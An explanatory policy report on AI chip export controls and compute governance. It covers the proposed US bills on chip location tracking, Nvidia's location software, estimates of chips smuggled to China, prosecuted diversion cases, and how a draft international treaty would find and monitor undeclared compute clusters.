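By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on December 3 to include it along with two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 it had not released the final text of this year's, so the deadlines and permitted mechanisms could still change.

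### Objections from companies and from China

China's government made the fear of hidden controls in American chips a public issue. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued publicly against adding any. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

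CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the text can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. That answers part of the objection. Reporting a chip's distance from a server also doesn't switch the chip off or expose the data it is processing. But a foreign buyer still has to install firmware that an American company wrote under an American law, and a promise in that law may not reassure a government that distrusts both.

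The industry's other main objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm Foster's account.

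Nvidia's own product is better evidence than a private conversation. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. Customers can show the results to US auditors. Location checks are hard to call infeasible when Nvidia is making them a condition of sale, though the association could still be right that no one has tested them against determined smugglers.

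Fleet Intelligence also falls well short of what CSET recommends. It covers a little over 100,000 chips. Even if each were worth three H100s, that would be about 1.5 percent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start or what happens to companies that refuse. The software depends on signed reports, which according to Voltgrid News work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. That would leave out the H100 and H200. The cloud company would also run the software itself, even though it may be the smuggler.

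Three days after that announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said the company had complied with export controls. Both could be true, since a legal sale to a distributor can be the first step in smuggling. If so, stricter checks at the point of sale would miss some diversion that later location checks might catch.

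Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it, and doubts that tracking could work at scale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* replies that even an imperfect check would give investigators an early warning. That is a good answer for smuggling but not for remote use, because a chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The November rule on remote access therefore needs customer records as well.

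Some critics also fear that tracking would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. CSIS raises doubts about how tracking would affect trust in American technology. China has continued to attack the legislation, including in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defense package (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But CAIS Action Fund argues that verification could increase exports, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise consider too risky.

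This seems plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where exports now need a license because of the risk of diversion. For buyers who could already get chips freely, location checks would add a burden. But of the five companies whose designs provide most of the world's AI computing power, all but Huawei are American. Buyers who wanted to avoid American tracking would mostly have to turn to Huawei, and how many could do so depends on how many chips it can make beyond what China needs.

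## Finding chips that the register misses

Inspections and location checks cover only registered chips. A register that opened today would miss smuggled chips, chips bought earlier and never declared, and many chips made in China. To find them, authorities would have to look for other evidence, such as sales and customs records, electricity use, construction work and reports from people who know about the chips.

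### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published totals come from models. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, order large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and send some of them on to China. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

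Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 using two methods. On the export side, it adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, adjusts down for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales up for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of dealers by the amount each seems to sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

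The next table counts physical chips. It includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million |

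The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS.

Proven cases give only a minimum, because they leave out any smuggling that went unnoticed. Allegations don't give a reliable minimum, since some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI found allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents and calls that total "neither a ceiling nor a floor", although it thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher.

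Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. One is the Super Micro case, described below. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If investigators and reporters had missed these two cases, the alleged total would be about 30,000 chips and smuggling would look like a minor problem. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, and the estimated total is eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80 percent.

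Governments can also check for smuggling by comparing customs records, at little expense and without a register. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has to lie to customs when exporting the chips but has less reason to lie when importing them, because selling them is legal in China. The gap could partly reflect differences in how the two countries classify goods, and it doesn't identify any particular chip.

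### Two cases from prosecutors' files

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro, a California company. The defendants were Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

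The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought. Prosecutors quantify the diversion only for a few weeks in spring 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. They allege that most of the rest went there too.

The chain of custody broke at the Southeast Asian company. To hide this, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

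Switching on a few of the servers would have exposed the trick, because a dummy has no working chip to report an ID or answer a ping. Checking the buyer's electricity supply might have exposed it before the first shipment. Epoch AI estimates the purchases at roughly 80,000 chips. If all of them were H100s, which draw about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other overheads, they would need about 112 megawatts. Many were newer models that use more. The indictment alleges that the company could not store or use what it was buying.

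Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant.

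The Taiwanese case is smaller, involving about 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips, or about 1,000 chips if each server held the usual eight. Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026. Eight face charges of forgery and breach of trust, and the ninth faces separate charges over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026).

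Nvidia already had rules that should have stopped the sale. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) reports that buyers had to be on an approved list and could not resell, and that any order of eight or more servers required a site visit. The data hall named in the order had too little power and bandwidth for 130 servers. Prosecutors say an Nvidia manager knew this but told his superiors by email that the check was complete.

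The buyer allegedly resold 74 servers at an illegal profit of $21.2 million, or nearly $290,000 per server. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56 servers, which the exporters had declared as bound for Japan.

The declared destination was false before the first server shipped. Location verification could have detected the move, but only after the chips had left. An honest inspection of the site would have stopped the sale, so it shouldn't be left to anyone who wants the sale to go through.

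Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner whom US authorities accuse of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers.

### Chips sold before the register

On the day a register opens, chips bought legally beforehand are a bigger gap in the register than smuggled chips. The five largest owners could probably list theirs quickly, but other owners held nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If those owners declared 95 percent, about 300,000 would still be unregistered, which is 30 times the number needed to repeat GPT-4's training run in 47 days.

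Authorities could look for missing chips by comparing old sales records with the register. Suppose Nvidia's records show that a distributor bought 10,000 chips in 2023, but today's owners declare only 9,200 chips with IDs from those shipments. The distributor would then have to say who bought the other 800. Tracing chips this way gets harder every year, as resellers close and companies throw away invoices.

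Registering only new chips would be much easier, but existing chips would stay off the register for as long as they work. If the world's stock doubled every year, unregistered chips would fall to an eighth of the total after three years. They would still amount to 20 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had broken.

### Chips made in China

American sales records don't cover chips designed by Huawei and made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. US officials estimated that it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Output has probably grown since then.

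Analysts generally consider Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, comparable to an H100. If they are right, 200,000 chips would be about 1 percent of the world's stock, but they could repeat GPT-4's training run in under three days.

Some of Huawei's chips came from TSMC, and CNAS noted in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation for its part in making them. Those dies should at least appear in TSMC's production records. Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's output of Huawei chips from what SMIC's factories and their customers have to import. In 2025 China produced almost no high-bandwidth memory, so imports and stockpiles set a rough ceiling on the number of finished chips. The ceiling will become less useful as Chinese memory makers catch up. An exact count would require inspectors inside SMIC's factories, which would need China's consent.

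### Looking for buildings instead of chips

Authorities could also search for the places where many chips are running. The table multiplies the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 by several cluster sizes.

| H100s in one place | Power | Roughly the same as |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 115,000 American homes |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | A large factory |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | A hospital or large office building |
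| 100 | 140 kilowatts | One fast charger for electric cars |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Two or three home car chargers |

A site that draws 140 megawatts needs its own substation. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually outdoors or on the roof. Satellites can photograph both the substation and the cooling equipment. Building permits, utility filings and transformer orders provide further evidence.

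Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power of large data centers, partly by measuring their cooling equipment. This is good evidence that analysts can estimate a known site's power without the owner's help. It is weaker evidence that they could find a hidden site, because companies or local newspapers have usually announced the sites that Epoch AI studies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that undeclared data centers are easy to detect. That seems right for a new site with 100,000 chips but not for one with 1,000, which uses no more power than many ordinary buildings. A cluster of 10,000 chips might stand out in an empty field but not inside a steelworks, a military base or a large cloud data center that already draws 200 megawatts. A satellite image of a cloud data center doesn't show which chips are inside.

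The claim is therefore stronger for some rules than for others. By the estimates used for inspections, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 193,000 H100s for a month and draw about 270 megawatts. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 390 H100s for a month and draw about half a megawatt. Newer chips do more work per watt, which lowers both power figures. Spreading a training run over many small sites makes it even harder to detect this way.

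Even a small cluster needs people to buy, install and run it, and any of them might report it. In the Taiwanese case, though, prosecutors allege that a Super Micro sales manager who discovered where the servers were going took a share of the profits instead. CNAS wants Congress to pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, giving them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. CNAS thinks several of the smuggling cases could have brought a $200 million penalty, which at those rates would earn the informant $20 million to $60 million, more than most smugglers could offer.

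Rewards would probably do less to expose a secret government project, because informants risk prison and there may be no fine to share with them. Other countries would then depend more on their own spies and intercepted communications.

### How the draft treaty would close the gaps

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 combines nearly all of these methods. Owners would have to declare their chips. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would look for undeclared chips, using sales records, power monitoring, public sources and whistleblowers. Members could also request visits to suspicious sites in other member countries, known as challenge inspections.

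The treaty would then move all groups of chips above its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips there. Their first task would be to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of the inspections.

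Moving the chips into monitored facilities would make the search easier. Today, an inspector who finds 5,000 chips in a warehouse has to work out what they are for. Under the treaty, finding them outside those facilities would prove a violation.

Using several methods also means that none of them has to work every time. If sales records, power data and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, and their failures were unrelated, the cluster would escape all three one time in eight. In practice, the methods often fail together. A cluster small enough to escape power monitoring will probably also escape satellites, and a government can falsify sales records and silence informants at the same time.

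Other proposals from 2025 depend less on finding small clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on export licensing and each country's own intelligence. This fits their concern that a rival state might try to dominate through AI, which would probably take a very large and visible project. Al Ramiah and colleagues also focus on large training runs. Only the draft treaty tries to control clusters that use as little power as a few car chargers, so it needs far more inspection and reporting.

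### Objections and replies

The most obvious worry is that a government could sign the treaty and keep a secret cluster. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will not trust each other, so the treaty would support each country's own efforts to check on the other. That is a reasonable answer for very large projects, but finding a cluster of 1,000 chips on a military base would depend on good spies or a lucky tip, and on the host government letting inspectors in.

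Critics can also object that the system would be intrusive. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, that the agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. They consider these risks smaller than those of continuing to race toward superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose working up to it in stages. They also argue that both countries have reason to want a joint agreement, since an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the two agreed, they could draw in other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions if necessary. But China already objects to American location checks on exported chips, and letting foreign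 inspectors into its fabs and data centers would be a much larger concession.

Falling compute needs are probably the hardest problem. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the treaty's limit. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit about 15 months later. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 10²², the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could finish it in about a week without breaking any rule on cluster size.

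Scher and colleagues reply that the thresholds can change and that the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Lower thresholds would mean searching for even smaller clusters. The research restrictions address the cause more directly, but they would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm without using enough electricity for anyone to notice. Scher and colleagues would therefore rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.
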